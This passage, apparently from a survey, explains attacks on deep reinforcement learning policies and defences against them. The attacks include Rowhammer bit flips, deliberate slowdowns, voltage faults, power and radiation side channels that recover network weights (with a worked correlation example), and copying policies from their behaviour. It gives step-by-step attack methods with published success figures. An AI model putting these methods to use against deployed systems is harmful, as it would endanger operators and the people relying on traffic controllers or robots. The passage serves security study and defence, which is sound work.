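Flipping the highest exponent bit does the most damage, and one bit in 32 is of this kind. The larger network would therefore have about 8 of these among its vulnerable bits on the A4000 and 44 on the A5000, while the smaller one would probably have none. At GPUHammer's rate of 16 flips per gigabyte, even the larger network would usually have had no vulnerable bits.

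These figures overstate what random flips would do, because many cells flip in only one direction and the stored bit may already have the value they flip to. But in one of Hu and colleagues' tests, 347 of 379 flips turned a 0 into a 1, which is the harmful direction for the highest exponent bit of a small weight. The estimate doesn't cover an attacker who can place the policy's weights in a vulnerable part of memory. A small network would be less safe against that attacker than the table suggests.

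A takeover is the worst outcome because the attacker can read the weights, replace them with any others, or leave them alone and change the code that picks the action. This removes the main practical obstacle to InfRLhammer, which needs exact changes that random flips rarely provide. On a vulnerable card with ECC off, a skilled attacker might need only minutes to take over. With ECC on, the only demonstration took four days of preparation on one card with no other users, and a cloud customer may not keep the same card for that long.

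Sims wrote in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs*, before GPUThor, that nobody had reported a Rowhammer attack outside research. The GPUThor team planned to release its code on 15 November 2026, which would reduce the skill an attacker needs.

### Slowing the policy down

A tenant can also delay a policy's decisions without corrupting anything. Programs on the same machine compete for processor time, cache and memory access. In 2007, Moscibroda and Mutlu reported in *Memory Performance Attacks* that one program could make another run 2.9 times slower on a real dual-core computer, just by how it used memory. On a time-shared GPU, a policy that competes with three equally busy programs might take about four times as long.

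Whether a slowdown matters depends on how much time the policy has to spare. The junction system of Li and colleagues normally takes 38 milliseconds of a one-second interval. A 2.9-fold slowdown would raise that to 110 milliseconds, still within the interval. An attacker would have to slow the whole process about 26-fold to make it miss the deadline. But a robot that takes 10 milliseconds to decide and must act every 20 milliseconds would miss its deadline if slowed just over twofold.

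Most experiments on late decisions deal with accidental delay. In Al Rafi and colleagues' traffic simulations, the delays that hurt the deep Q-network were much longer than crowding a machine would normally cause, though a crashed GPU could cause them. In *Reinforcement Learning with Random Delays* (2021), Bouteiller, Ramstedt and colleagues applied shorter, random delays to the observations and actions of deep agents that controlled simulated robots. They developed a training method that coped with these delays significantly better than a standard one.

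An attacker would time delays deliberately. They could slow down a traffic controller at rush hour rather than at night, or wait to delay a robot until it is off balance. Results for accidental delays may therefore understate the damage. Training with random delays may not help much if the attacker's delays differ from those used in training.

In *Reward Delay Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Sarkar, Feng and colleagues delayed the rewards of deep Q-learning agents in simulation, so that the agents credited the wrong actions. Even simple versions of the attack were very effective at lowering the agents' reward, and making sure that rewards arrived in the right order did not stop it. However, the attacker in these experiments controlled the timing of each reward. A tenant who crowds a cloud machine slows everything at once and can't easily choose which message arrives late.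 No published experiment seems to have tested that kind of crowding against a reinforcement learning agent.

### Voltage and frequency controls

Modern processors let software adjust their voltage and clock speed to save power. An attacker who controls these settings can cause the same timing errors as a voltage or clock glitch without touching the device. In 2017, Tang, Sethumadhavan and Stolfo used this method in *CLKSCREW* to extract a secret key from the protected part of a phone. *Plundervolt*, published in 2020, describes a similar attack on Intel processors, and Intel responded with updates that lock the voltage setting. Both attacks targeted encryption and other security code, not reinforcement learning agents.

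Both attacks require control of the operating system, which an ordinary cloud customer doesn't have. An attacker who has it can overwrite an unprotected policy directly, which is easier than causing faults through the voltage. Voltage faults are useful mainly if the policy runs inside a trusted execution environment that the operating system can't read or change. On an edge device, the attacker could also lower the clock speed until the policy misses its deadlines. That would be easier than causing precise faults, and the operator might mistake the slowdown for an overheated or ageing processor.

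### Causing flips through a camera or microphone

Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Rowhammer Attack using Adversarial Observations on Federated Learning Clients*, propose an attack that doesn't require running any program on the victim's machine. The attacker uses reinforcement learning, and the victim is a federated learning server. In the experiments, the server's client devices were learning to recognise speech or sort pictures.

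The attack has four stages:

1. A PPO agent designs sounds or image patches, which the attacker plays or displays near the devices.
2. The devices' microphones or cameras pick these up, and the disturbed data affects what the devices learn.
3. To save bandwidth, each device sends the server only its largest changes. The disturbance makes these changes fall on the same few parameters again and again.
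4. The server keeps writing to the same small area of memory, which is meant to flip bits in the neighbouring rows.

The PPO agent achieved a repeated update rate of about 70%. This rate measures how often updates hit the same parameters. Yuan and colleagues conclude that these repeated updates effectively induce bit flips in the server's memory, but Rowhammer also depends on how fast the server accesses those parameters.

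Hu and colleagues cite a threshold of about 10,000 activations for DDR4, a common type of server memory. Memory is typically refreshed every 64 milliseconds, so by a rough calculation the server would have to activate the same row more than 150,000 times per second. If each update caused one activation, it would need that many updates per second. One update could cause several activations, but only if the server switched between rows each time and the data did not stay in the processor's cache. Attackers who run their own code can force both conditions, whereas someone who plays sounds to a microphone has to rely on the server's software to create them.

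Attacks over a network are possible in principle. In *Throwhammer* (2018), Tatar and colleagues flipped bits in a remote machine by sending it messages over a very fast network that gave direct access to its memory. But they controlled the messages, while Yuan and colleagues' attacker can influence messages only through what distant devices see or hear.

If the attack worked, it could also threaten groups of reinforcement learning agents that share a server, like the grid agents and drones that Wan and colleagues simulated, though Yuan and colleagues did not test such a group. Their attack depends on the server receiving only the largest changes, so an operator with enough bandwidth could weaken it by having every device send all of its updates.

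## Can the policy's parameters be read from the hardware?

An attacker who uses Rowhammer to take over a computer can copy a policy's weights from its memory. Someone holding the device may not need to break into the software, because the power a chip draws and the radio waves it gives off vary slightly with the numbers it is processing. A physical by-product that reveals secret data is called a side channel.

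An attacker who steals a policy's weights doesn't have to train one and gains the knowledge that attacks such as InfRLhammer require. Researchers have recovered some weights from image classifiers on real edge hardware. But Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) write in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* that they know of no attack that has recovered every layer of a trained network of realistic depth from an edge device. No published attack of this kind seems to have targeted a reinforcement learning policy.

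### How a power measurement reveals a weight

Changing a stored bit inside a chip takes a little energy. Attackers usually predict that energy with one of two rules. The Hamming weight rule counts the 1s in a number, and the Hamming distance rule counts the bits that change when one number overwrites another. If 9 (1001 in binary) overwrites 6 (0110), the Hamming weight of the new number is 2, but the Hamming distance is 4 because every bit changes.

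Correlation analysis uses such a rule to test guesses about a secret weight:

1. The attacker records the chip's power use or radiation while it processes inputs that the attacker knows. One recording is called a trace.
2. For every value the weight could have, the attacker works out what the chip would have calculated and predicts the power use.
3. The attacker keeps the guess whose predictions best match the recordings.

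Suppose a chip multiplies the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 5 by a secret weight of 3. The products are 3, 6, 9 and 15, which contain 2, 2, 2 and 4 ones in binary. If power use tracks that count exactly, four guesses at the weight compare as follows.

| Guess | Predicted products | Ones in each product | Correlation with measured power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2, 4, 6, 10 | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 3, 6, 9, 15 | 2, 2, 2, 4 | 1 |
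| 5 | 5, 10, 15, 25 | 2, 2, 4, 3 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 6, 12, 18, 30 | 2, 2, 2, 4 | 1 |

A correlation of 1 means predictions and measurements rise and fall exactly together. For the guess 2, the predicted counts differ from their average by −0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The measured counts differ from their average by −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 1.5. Multiplying each predicted difference by the matching measured one and adding the products gives 1. The squared differences add to 1 for the predictions and 3 for the measurements, so the correlation is 1/√(1 × 3), or about 0.58.

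The guess 6 fits as well as the correct answer because doubling a binary number only adds a 0 at the end. The number of ones stays the same for every input, so more measurements would not help.

The next step of the calculation usually helps tell the two guesses apart. A neuron adds up many products, and the chip keeps a running total, which researchers call a partial sum. If the total is already 1, then for inputs of 1, 2, 3 and 5, a weight of 3 gives new totals of 4, 7, 10 and 16, which contain 1, 3, 2 and 1 ones in binary. A weight of 6 gives 7, 13, 19 and 31, which contain 3, 3, 3 and 5 ones.

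Partial sums also keep the search small. An attacker who has found the earlier weights can calculate the total so far and test one new weight at a time. In the experiments below, a 16-bit weight had about 35,000 plausible values, so guessing two weights at once would mean testing more than a billion pairs.

The attacker therefore needs to know the inputs, the network's layout and roughly how the software orders its sums. At a junction, the inputs might be vehicle counts that someone could read from the sensor link. In a review of neural network extraction through physical side channels, Horváth, Lauret and colleagues (2024) note that attackers are also generally assumed to have an identical device to practise on, and that the victim's device is assumed to have no countermeasures.

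### What researchers have recovered from edge chips

Four experiments show how far this has come. All of them attacked real hardware, and all the victims were image classifiers.

| Attack | Chip | What it recovered | Layers covered | Traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BarraCUDA | Nvidia Jetson Nano | Weights | First two | Up to 20 million |
| BarraCUDA | Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano | Weights | First | Up to 3 million |
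| TPUXtract | Google Edge TPU | Architecture only | All | Not comparable |
| Kraken | Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano | Weights | First of two | 100,000 or 300,000 on average |

The Jetson is a family of small computers for robots, cameras and drones. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) removed the heat sinks from two Jetson models and recorded the radiation with a probe held close to the board. On the older Jetson Nano, which stored weights as 16-bit floating-point numbers, collecting the recordings took 10 days and aligning them took another day or two. After that, each weight took about six minutes to calculate.

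Horvath and colleagues report recovering 9,564 parameters. The network they attacked, a version of EfficientNet-B0, normally has about 5.3 million. At six minutes each, recovering them all would take one machine about 60 years, though many machines could share the work. They say they lacked the computing resources to copy the whole network, but that a rich company or a state would have enough. A network of 340 weights, like the one Slooff and colleagues ran on a microcontroller, would take only 34 hours at that speed.

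The recovered weights were probably not all exact. Qaiss and colleagues, including three members of the BarraCUDA team, later simulated the experiment and adjusted the noise until the outcome resembled the original. Their simulated attack recovered 86% of the first layer's weights and 76% of the second layer's exactly. At each step, it used the true values of all earlier weights, so errors could not build up as they would in a real theft.

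On the newer Jetson Orin Nano, which stored weights as 8-bit integers, 300,000 traces were enough on average to recover a weight, but the attacker had to choose the inputs. The chip adds four products in one step, so an attacker may have to test about 4.3 billion combinations of four weights instead of 256 values of one. In the first layer, the attacker can avoid this by setting three of the four inputs to zero. This is harder in deeper layers, where the inputs come from earlier layers.

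The same method worked on a dense layer, and many small policies consist entirely of dense layers. Every neuron in a dense layer receives all of the layer's inputs, so one set of traces is enough for the whole layer, however wide it is.

*Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026), a paper by some of the same researchers, improves on this by predicting the power use of many calculations at once. A GPU runs its work in groups of 32 parallel threads, and several of these multiply the same weight by different inputs at the same moment. BarraCUDA modelled one thread and treated the rest as noise, while *Kraken* added up the predictions for all the calculations in the group that use the weight. It recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network, again with chosen inputs. The paper gives the average number of traces as 300,000 in one sentence and 100,000 in the next.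 In the best example, which combined three thread groups, a weight took only about 10,000.

The researchers also tried to recover weights without touching the device. An antenna a metre from a desktop graphics card picked up traces of a language model's weights through a sheet of glass. They assumed the attacker already knew seven neighbouring weights and was trying to find the eighth. After two million recordings, the correct value ranked first among 5,106 candidates in one case, fifth in another and twelfth in the third. They say the method is not yet practical.

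*TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) recovered the architecture of large neural networks, such as ResNet-50, running on Google's Edge TPU. The chip is designed only to run neural networks, and its internal workings are secret. The attack identified the type, size and settings of each layer with 99.91% accuracy, but it recovered no weights.

Their method runs candidate layers on the same kind of chip, compares the radiation with the recording of the target and keeps the best match before moving on to the next layer. Earlier methods mostly recognised architectures they had already seen. For example, in *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU*, Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024) could identify which of 15 well-known image networks was running on a Jetson Nano from a single trace, but the attacker had to know that the target was one of the 15.

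An attacker cannot predict what a policy will do from its architecture alone. But attacks on weights assume that the architecture is known, so an attacker could first use TPUXtract's approach to recover it. This step may be unnecessary for many policies because developers often reuse standard architectures.

### Reading the weights from memory or a cable

An attacker can also sometimes read the bits of the weights where the chip stores or moves them. *DeepSteal* (2022) describes how to use Rowhammer to read bits instead of changing them. Whether a vulnerable bit flips depends partly on the bits stored next to it, so attackers can watch flips in their own memory and infer what a neighbouring row contains. In tests on image classifiers, this recovered only part of each model's weights, so the attackers trained a substitute network to fill in the rest.

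*Hermes Attack* (2021) describes tapping the connection between a computer's main processor and a separate GPU. The weights cross this connection as ordinary digital data, so the attackers could rebuild whole image classifiers with no loss of accuracy. The attack requires access to the connection inside the machine. A Jetson has its processor and GPU on the same chip, so it has no such connection to tap.

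Kurian and colleagues also list a cold boot attack on Intel's Neural Compute Stick 2, a plug-in accelerator. Memory keeps its contents for a short time after losing power, especially when cold, so a quick attacker can read them. The attack recovered weights but left many possible architectures. None of these three attacks targeted a reinforcement learning agent.

If the device stores the policy unencrypted in a separate memory chip, an attacker can copy the chip in minutes and get every weight exactly. An operator who worries only about subtle power measurements could miss this easier route.

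### Why a whole network is much harder to recover

Most earlier studies stopped after recovering a few weights or the first layers. Qaiss and colleagues examined what would happen if an attacker continued through the whole network. They simulated an attacker with perfect measurements of the Hamming weight or Hamming distance of each partial sum, and tested the attack on trained image classifiers.

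| Target | Layers | Traces without noise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key of the AES cipher | One step attacked | Fewer than 10 | Exact key |
| Small image network | 8 | 5,000 | Copy as accurate as the original |
| Same network | 8 | 150,000 | Some weights still wrong |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 20,000 | Copy as accurate as the original |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 200,000 | Extraction fails near the end |

VGG-11 and ResNet-18 each have roughly 10 million weights, so depth seems to matter more than size. In VGG-11, 500 traces were enough for a good copy of the second layer, but the third needed 1,000, the fourth 2,000 and the fifth 5,000. The failed attempt on ResNet-18 used about 2,400 hours of GPU time, which would cost more than $5,000 to rent.

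One cause is rounding. A 16-bit floating-point number keeps only about three significant decimal digits, and the gaps between neighbouring numbers grow with their size. The gap is about 0.0005 between 0.5 and 1, but about 0.008 between 8 and 16. Suppose the running total is 8, the input is 1 and the secret weight is 0.5. The chip stores 8.5. If the weight were the next possible number, about 0.5005, the chip would round the exact total of 8.5005 to 8.5 as well. Both weights produce the same bits, so an attacker cannot distinguish them by measuring the total.

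The total tends to grow as the chip adds more products, so later weights are harder to distinguish from nearby values. For the second weight in a group, the correct value and its closest neighbour gave identical totals for about half of the inputs, and this figure approached 100% for the last weights in long sums. Ciphers avoid this problem because they use whole numbers and changing one bit of the key affects much of the result.

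The other cause is a lack of variety in the deeper layers. Correlation analysis works only if the numbers multiplied by the weight keep changing. A classifier gradually discards details, because different pictures of cats should all get the same label. Many networks also turn every negative number into zero between layers. If a weight's input is zero in every trace, the weight has no effect to measure.

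The choice of pictures therefore made a large difference. Real photographs produced far more variety in the deeper layers than random pixels did. The choice of victim network also mattered a lot. The network attacked in BarraCUDA had random weights, and when Qaiss and colleagues gave their small network random weights too, its outputs either overflowed or shrank towards zero. The attack then got every weight wrong from the fourth or fifth layer on. Tests on untrained networks may therefore be a poor guide to how well an attack works on the trained networks people want to steal.

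### A good copy needs fewer traces than an exact one

The copy of the eight-layer network made from 5,000 traces was as accurate as the original, though many of its weights were slightly off. Rounding can make two neighbouring weights give the same total, and then it hardly matters which one the copy contains. A wrong negative number also does no harm if the next step turns all negative numbers into zero, and a weight whose input is always zero can have any value.

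A more serious error is to recover all of a neuron's weights with the wrong sign. This can happen when the neuron's inputs are all zero or positive, because reversing every sign then barely changes the predictions. In the last layer of the small network, this error made the copy misclassify a whole category of pictures. The attackers could detect it by testing the copy on a few labelled pictures, and then correct the signs.

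Qaiss and colleagues also used the copy to design misleading images, which fooled the original model almost as often as images designed on an exact replica. An attacker who recovers only the early layers can keep them and train the rest, which takes less data than training the whole model from scratch.

An approximate copy of this kind might be accurate enough for some bit-flip attacks, though no experiment has combined the two attacks. An attacker would predict almost the same effect from flipping a weight's sign whether the copy gives the weight as 0.5 or 0.5005. A copy made from the policy's observed behaviour may not allow such predictions, because its weights need not resemble the original ones.

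### What noise does to these figures

All of these numbers are for perfect measurements. When Qaiss and colleagues added a little random noise to the traces of the eight-layer network, the attack needed about 100 times as many traces. They estimated a realistic noise level using the simulation that imitated BarraCUDA. The matching noise had a standard deviation of 850, while the signal, the number of changed bits in a 16-bit number, is at most 16.

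Averaging many traces can still bring out a signal that weak, but slowly. With 12.24 million traces of a trained EfficientNet-B0, the simulated attack recovered only 34% of the first layer's weights exactly. In the second layer, where errors from the first had added up, it recovered less than 2%. Better equipment would lower the noise, and Kraken's method of combining calculations makes better use of each trace. Qaiss and colleagues doubt such improvements will be enough to recover whole networks and think attackers will need new techniques.

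### What this suggests for policy networks

Policy networks are often much shallower than image classifiers. The deep Q-network that learned to play Atari games in 2015, which many later projects copied, has five layers. If the figures for VGG-11 carried over, an attacker with perfect measurements might need a few thousand traces to make a useful copy of a policy with three to five layers. The attacker would hardly face the obstacle that made the simulated attack on ResNet-18 fail.

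However, that comparison leaves out noise, which already defeated the attack in the first layer. A shallow policy does not help the attacker overcome noise, but a different chip might. The estimate of 850 comes from a GPU that runs many calculations in parallel, whereas a microcontroller runs them one after another, which obscures less of the signal. In 2019, Batina and colleagues recovered weights from small networks on a simple microcontroller, although Kurian and colleagues note that this did not succeed on a 32-bit one. A tiny policy on a roadside microcontroller could be considerably easier to copy than the Jetson results imply.

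Policies stored as 8-bit integers may leak more clearly than floating-point ones, because adding integers does not introduce rounding errors in the running total. Common ways of converting weights to integers also scale them to give the largest weight the largest available value, so an attacker knows the size of one weight before measuring anything. Qaiss and colleagues leave integer networks to future work.

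The slow pace of some control tasks would make an attacker's job harder. A junction controller that decides every five seconds produces 17,280 traces a day. At that rate, collecting 5,000 traces takes about seven hours, but collecting 12.24 million takes almost two years. An attacker could collect them faster by removing the device, or buying an identical one with the same policy, and feeding it inputs in a laboratory. BarraCUDA collected about 23 traces per second that way. Training a separate policy for each junction would at least prevent one stolen device from revealing the policies of the others.

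Observations may also vary too little to distinguish between guesses at a weight. Suppose one input is 1 if a vehicle is waiting and 0 otherwise. Its product with the weight is then either the weight itself or zero, so every guess predicts higher power for 1 and low power for 0, and all of these guesses correlate perfectly with a noise-free measurement of the product. The attacker has to rely on the other inputs to vary the running total, and on a quiet road they may not vary much either.

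If the agent is still learning, its weights change while the attacker is recording. Traces recorded days apart would then come from slightly different policies, and averaging them would make the estimated weights less accurate. The attacker could avoid this by cutting off the rewards, or by recording a device on which learning has been switched off.

It is also unclear how well a copied policy would perform, because no side-channel experiment has measured the total reward that a copy earns. A classifier copied with a few wrong weights may give the same answer as the original for nearly every image, but an agent's small errors can build up over a long episode.

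The review by Horváth, Lauret and colleagues lists 27 physical attacks on neural networks, but none of the entries mentions a reinforcement learning policy. *SCARL* (2020) does combine the two subjects, but it uses reinforcement learning to attack a cipher. Newer work has also moved towards language models. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026), for example, is about recovering users' prompts and the model's output from radiation. The equivalent for an agent would be recovering its observations and actions, but at a road junction most of these can already be seen from the pavement.

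### Hiding the signal, and what it costs

After the BarraCUDA team reported its findings, Nvidia advised users to prevent physical access to the devices. This is sound advice for a device in a locked cabinet but helps little with a drone that someone else owns. Metal shielding would block the signal to the antenna a metre away, but it protects less against an attacker who can open the case and remove it.

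Cryptographers have long used two other methods. Shuffling randomizes the order of the multiplications, so the attacker no longer knows which part of a trace belongs to which weight. Masking splits each secret number into random parts. To hide 9, a chip might work with two numbers that differ by 9, such as 14 and 5 in one run and 31 and 22 in the next. Neither number reveals anything by itself, because both change at random every run.

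Shuffling and masking both slow the policy down, which matters if it has to act within a few milliseconds. They are also hard to add to a finished accelerator. Kurian, Dubey and colleagues point out in *No TPU Left Behind* (2025) that shuffling relies on a chip doing one calculation after another, while GPUs and TPUs do many at once. Masking needs special circuits or low-level instructions that the Edge TPU doesn't have.

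A defense with less overhead for 16-bit networks is to start each running total with the neuron's bias, a constant that the network normally adds at the end. The attacker then has to guess the bias and the first weight together, which raises the number of possibilities from about 65,000 to 4.3 billion. Horvath and colleagues proposed this in BarraCUDA but did not test it.

Kurian and colleagues changed the training rather than the chip. They trained several versions of every layer, which do the same job with different weights, and added a penalty for similarity to keep the versions different from one another. Each inference uses a randomly chosen version of each layer. With four versions of each layer, a five-layer network has 4⁵, or 1,024, possible combinations. An attacker who averages thousands of traces therefore mixes the signals of different weights.

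They tested this on image classifiers running on a real Edge TPU, using a standard statistical test for leakage that compares recordings made with a fixed input to recordings made with random ones. With sufficiently different versions, the result fell below the usual warning threshold for most of the network, and accuracy changed by less than 1%. The remaining layers still leaked. Even for the layers below the threshold, the test only detected no leakage in the recordings collected, and an attacker may be able to collect more.

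Memory use grows roughly in proportion to the number of versions, and computing time can too. The Edge TPU cannot run an instruction such as "if version 2, use these weights", so for some layers it calculates every version and multiplies the unwanted results by zero. With four versions, the 340-weight policy would need roughly 5.4 kilobytes and 17 milliseconds per decision, which a junction controller could easily handle. A microcontroller can choose a version before it starts calculating, so it should be able to avoid most of the extra time.

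A policy protected like this might choose different actions in the same situation, depending on which versions it draws. The same defense slightly changes a classifier's accuracy, but it adds some randomness to every decision an agent makes, and nobody has measured how much reward the agent loses as a result.

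## Can a policy be copied from its behaviour alone?

A thief may be able to copy a policy without touching the chip. Someone who records what the policy observes and how it responds can train a new network to respond the same way. They might get these records by querying the policy, watching it at work or eavesdropping on its network link. Unlike the attacks that read weights from hardware, this kind of model extraction has been tried on deep reinforcement learning agents. It worked, though all the agents attacked were simulated.

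### What a thief may want

A thief could want the policy's exact parameters, its behaviour or only its performance. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit*, left exact parameters aside, since behaviour alone doesn't pin them down. They set a limit on each of the other two:

|E[Σ r(sᵢ, aᵢ\*)] − E[Σ r(sᵢ, aᵢ)]| ≤ δ and E[d(A\*, A)] ≤ ξ

Here aᵢ\* is the original's action in state sᵢ and aᵢ is the copy's. The left-hand condition, called accuracy, requires their total rewards to be within δ of each other. The right-hand condition, called fidelity, requires the action sets A\* and A to be within a distance ξ of each other.

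Two traffic-light controllers could cause the same average delay and still choose different signals whenever the queues are nearly equal. A thief who only wants a working controller could use either, but one who plans to attack the original needs a faithful copy, because it will also make the original's mistakes.

### Why small errors grow

In imitation learning, one agent learns from records of another's behaviour. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, trains the agent to predict the recorded action from each observation, much as a classifier learns from labelled pictures.

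The records cover only the situations the original controller encountered. A good controller rarely lets a queue reach 40 vehicles, so a copy that mistakenly lets one grow that long has few examples of how to clear it.

Suppose a copied policy errs in 1% of familiar situations and never recovers from its first error. A classifier with that error rate would mislabel 2 of 200 pictures on average. Over 200 decisions, the copy has an 87% chance of making at least one error, and on average about 114 of the decisions come at or after the first one. Most real copies recover from some errors, so this is a worst case.

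Chen and colleagues proved that a good enough imitation method meets their definition of extraction. If the copy chooses differently only a few times, and those choices are worth at most δ in reward, the gap in total reward can't exceed δ. But the proof compares both policies on the same sequence of states, so it doesn't account for the drift just described. Their attack addresses this by letting the copy act in the environment while it learns.

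### Copying from a few thousand steps

Behzadan and Hsu (2019) had copied deep agents a year earlier, in *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*. They trained the victim agents with a deep Q-network (DQN), PPO and A2C, another actor-critic method. The agents played CartPole, a standard simulated task in which the agent balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right.

Behzadan and Hsu recorded 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 steps from each victim, including the rewards. Each copy learned Q-values from these records, with a penalty whenever another action's Q-value came too close to that of the action the victim had taken. They then trained the copy further in the attacker's own simulator. They stopped before the copies played optimally, but the copies still helped to attack the originals.

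### Guess the algorithm, then imitate

Chen and colleagues assumed an attacker who can run the victim in its normal environment and see its states and actions, but who doesn't know how its owner trained it. The attack has five steps:

1. Train 50 agents with each of five common algorithms on the victim's task, keeping only agents that perform well.
2. Record sequences of 200 actions from these agents, and train a classifier to name the algorithm from the actions alone.
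3. Record the victim's actions and let the classifier name its algorithm.
4. Train a copy with that algorithm against a second network, the discriminator. The discriminator sees states and actions from both policies and tries to tell which policy produced them. The copy earns reward by fooling it.
5. Compare the copy's score with the victim's, and repeat the training if it is lower.

In CartPole, the classifier identified the right algorithm 82.4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. That figure is probably a little high because Chen and colleagues split their recordings at random, so sequences from the same agent could end up in both the training and test data. When they trained new victims with different settings or an extra layer, average accuracy was 72% to 80%. The classifier was even more accurate in Pong, an Atari game with more actions to choose from.

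The copying itself was tested only in CartPole, where the copies reached 100% of the victim's score. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the attacker repeats the training until the scores match, and CartPole is easy enough that an agent trained from scratch can also do very well.

The result for behaviour is stronger evidence of copying. Chen and colleagues compared how often the victim and a PPO copy chose each action in the same states, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The divergence was below 0.05 in 97% of states. A copy could stay under that limit even if it pushed left 65% of the time where the victim did so 50% of the time, so the 97% is not the share of times the two chose the same action. But an agent trained from scratch with the same algorithm differed from the victim far more, so the copy had learned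 behaviour specific to the victim.

If the attacker guesses the wrong training algorithm, the copy rarely scores well. When Chen and colleagues used PPO to copy an agent trained with a different actor-critic method, the copy never reached the original's score. This may be a weakness of their imitation method, because later attackers copied policies without knowing the algorithm.

### Copying without the environment

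*Stealthy Imitation* (Zhuang, Nicolae and Fritz, 2024) considers a much more limited attacker. The attacker can send numbers to the policy and read the actions it returns, but has no simulator and doesn't know what the inputs mean or which values are realistic. One input might be a joint angle between −3 and 3, and another a temperature of about 300. The paper excludes policies that take images as input, because the range of pixel values is common knowledge.

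Their idea is that a policy behaves in complicated ways in the situations it trained for and more simply everywhere else. The inputs on which it is hardest to imitate are therefore probably the realistic ones. The attacker uses this to search for them:

1. Draw random queries from a bell curve for each input, and record the victim's actions.
2. Train a rough copy on these records.
3. Train another network to tell the copy's actions from the victim's, and give more weight to queries where the difference is easy to spot.
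4. Shift and resize the bell curves to fit the heavily weighted queries, then start again.

If three queries set an input to −1, 0 and 2 and receive weights of 1, 1 and 4, the new centre is (−1 + 0 + 8)/6, or about 1.2. At the end, the attacker returns to the curves on which the victim was hardest to imitate and trains the final copy there by behavioural cloning.

Zhuang and colleagues tested the idea behind the search on 600 made-up input distributions. The closer a distribution was to the real one, the harder the victim was to imitate, with rank correlations of 0.78 to 0.84 in absolute value. The table shows how well the final copies performed. The top three tasks use simulated walking or hopping bodies, and the others use a simulated Panda robot arm.

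| Task | Queries | Copy's return relative to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 50 million | 98% |
| Walker2D | 50 million | 101% |
| HalfCheetah | 50 million | 47% |
| Panda, reach a point | 10 million | About 100% |
| Panda, pick and place | 10 million | About 70% |
| Panda, slide an object | 10 million | About 21% |

In Hopper, 5 million queries were already enough for 97%. The copy did badly on the sliding task because the arm pushes the object once and then waits, so the copy mostly learned to wait. Zhuang and colleagues started the searches on the Panda tasks with bell curves that were deliberately off-centre but had the correct width, which a real attacker wouldn't know.

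An attack like this needs a policy that the attacker can query on demand. Five million queries take less than an hour and a half at 1,000 per second, but about 290 days at one every five seconds, the pace of the junction controller.

### When the attacker knows the goal

Background knowledge can replace most of the queries. Sajid, Shen and Shoukry (2023), in *Model Extraction Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning Based Controllers*, assumed an attacker who knows the network's layout and knows roughly what the reward is and how the system moves. Training stops when small changes to the weights no longer improve the reward, so before observing the victim, the attacker can search for every set of weights at which training might have stopped.

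For a simulated pendulum, this produced 2,047 candidate controllers. The attacker then watched the victim for 150 steps and discarded every candidate whose action differed from the victim's by more than 0.04, which left about four on average. In a second task, where a car has to climb out of a valley, a much looser limit of 0.55 reduced the number from 9,136 to about six.

Sajid and colleagues also proved that, under their assumptions, at least one surviving candidate stays within the limit in every state, including states the attacker never saw. The proof doesn't identify which one. In the car task, one of the three surviving candidates matched the victim throughout the observed run but broke the limit elsewhere.

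This is the closest anyone has come to recovering a policy's weights from behaviour, but the networks were tiny. The search samples a grid of possible weights, and with 340 weights, even two values per weight would give about 10¹⁰² points.

### What a copy is good for

An attacker who copies a policy can run it without paying for it. The copy can also help the attacker find inputs that may fool the original.

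Behzadan and Hsu counted how many of these inputs changed the victim's action in each 500-step game of CartPole:

| Steps recorded | DQN victim | A2C victim | PPO victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 175 | 156 | 174 |
| 2,500 | 78 | 151 | 113 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 22 | 75 |

They also used the copies to train an attacking agent that chose when to interfere. It eliminated almost the whole score with about 6 to 11 disturbances per game, even when the copy came from only 1,000 steps. However, the experiment assumed that every disturbance produced exactly the action the attacker wanted, and the table shows that this is far from certain.

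Chen and colleagues found in Pong that inputs that misled the attacker's model also misled the victim more often when both were trained with the same type of algorithm. An attacker may not need to copy the victim, however. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) describes an attack in which the attacker trains a stand-in on recordings of the task done safely. These recordings can come from another policy, and the attacker sends the victim no extra queries. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) describes how, in competitive games, a model of the opponent can help train an agent to beat that opponent.

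### What a policy reveals about its training

A policy's behaviour can also reveal the environment it was trained in. In *How You Act Tells a Lot*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2019) removed every obstacle from a small map and found that a DQN agent still followed its old route, because it had memorised the map instead of learning to navigate.

The researchers then tried to recover floor plans from trained agents. The agents moved through simulated 7×7 grids, sensing the distance to the nearest wall in eight directions. The attacker generated random floor plans, worked out the best policy for each and counted how often its actions matched the victim agent's. A genetic algorithm kept the plans with the most matches, combined pairs of them and made random changes.

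The best guesses got 89.6% of cells right for DQN agents and 95.8% for agents trained with a policy-gradient method. Random search, given slightly more time, got 61% and 69%, so a good part of each score can be reached without a sophisticated attack. The policy-gradient agents leaked more because the attacker saw the probability of every action, which an ordinary observer would have to estimate from many repeated choices. The attacker also knew the reward, the position of the goal and some layout rules, such as walls being one cell thick.

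In other tests, the attacker had to pick the victim's training conditions from a short list. Pan and colleagues picked the correct road friction in a racing simulator from five options 94.3% of the time. For simulated robots, they were right 81% to 89% of the time when picking the configuration from six or nine options.

Revealing the training environment matters little for a traffic signal, since anyone can see the junction, but it matters more for a robot trained inside a private building. Pan and colleagues suggest that a policy that works in many environments would reveal less about any one of them, but they did not test this.

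### Do watermarks survive copying?

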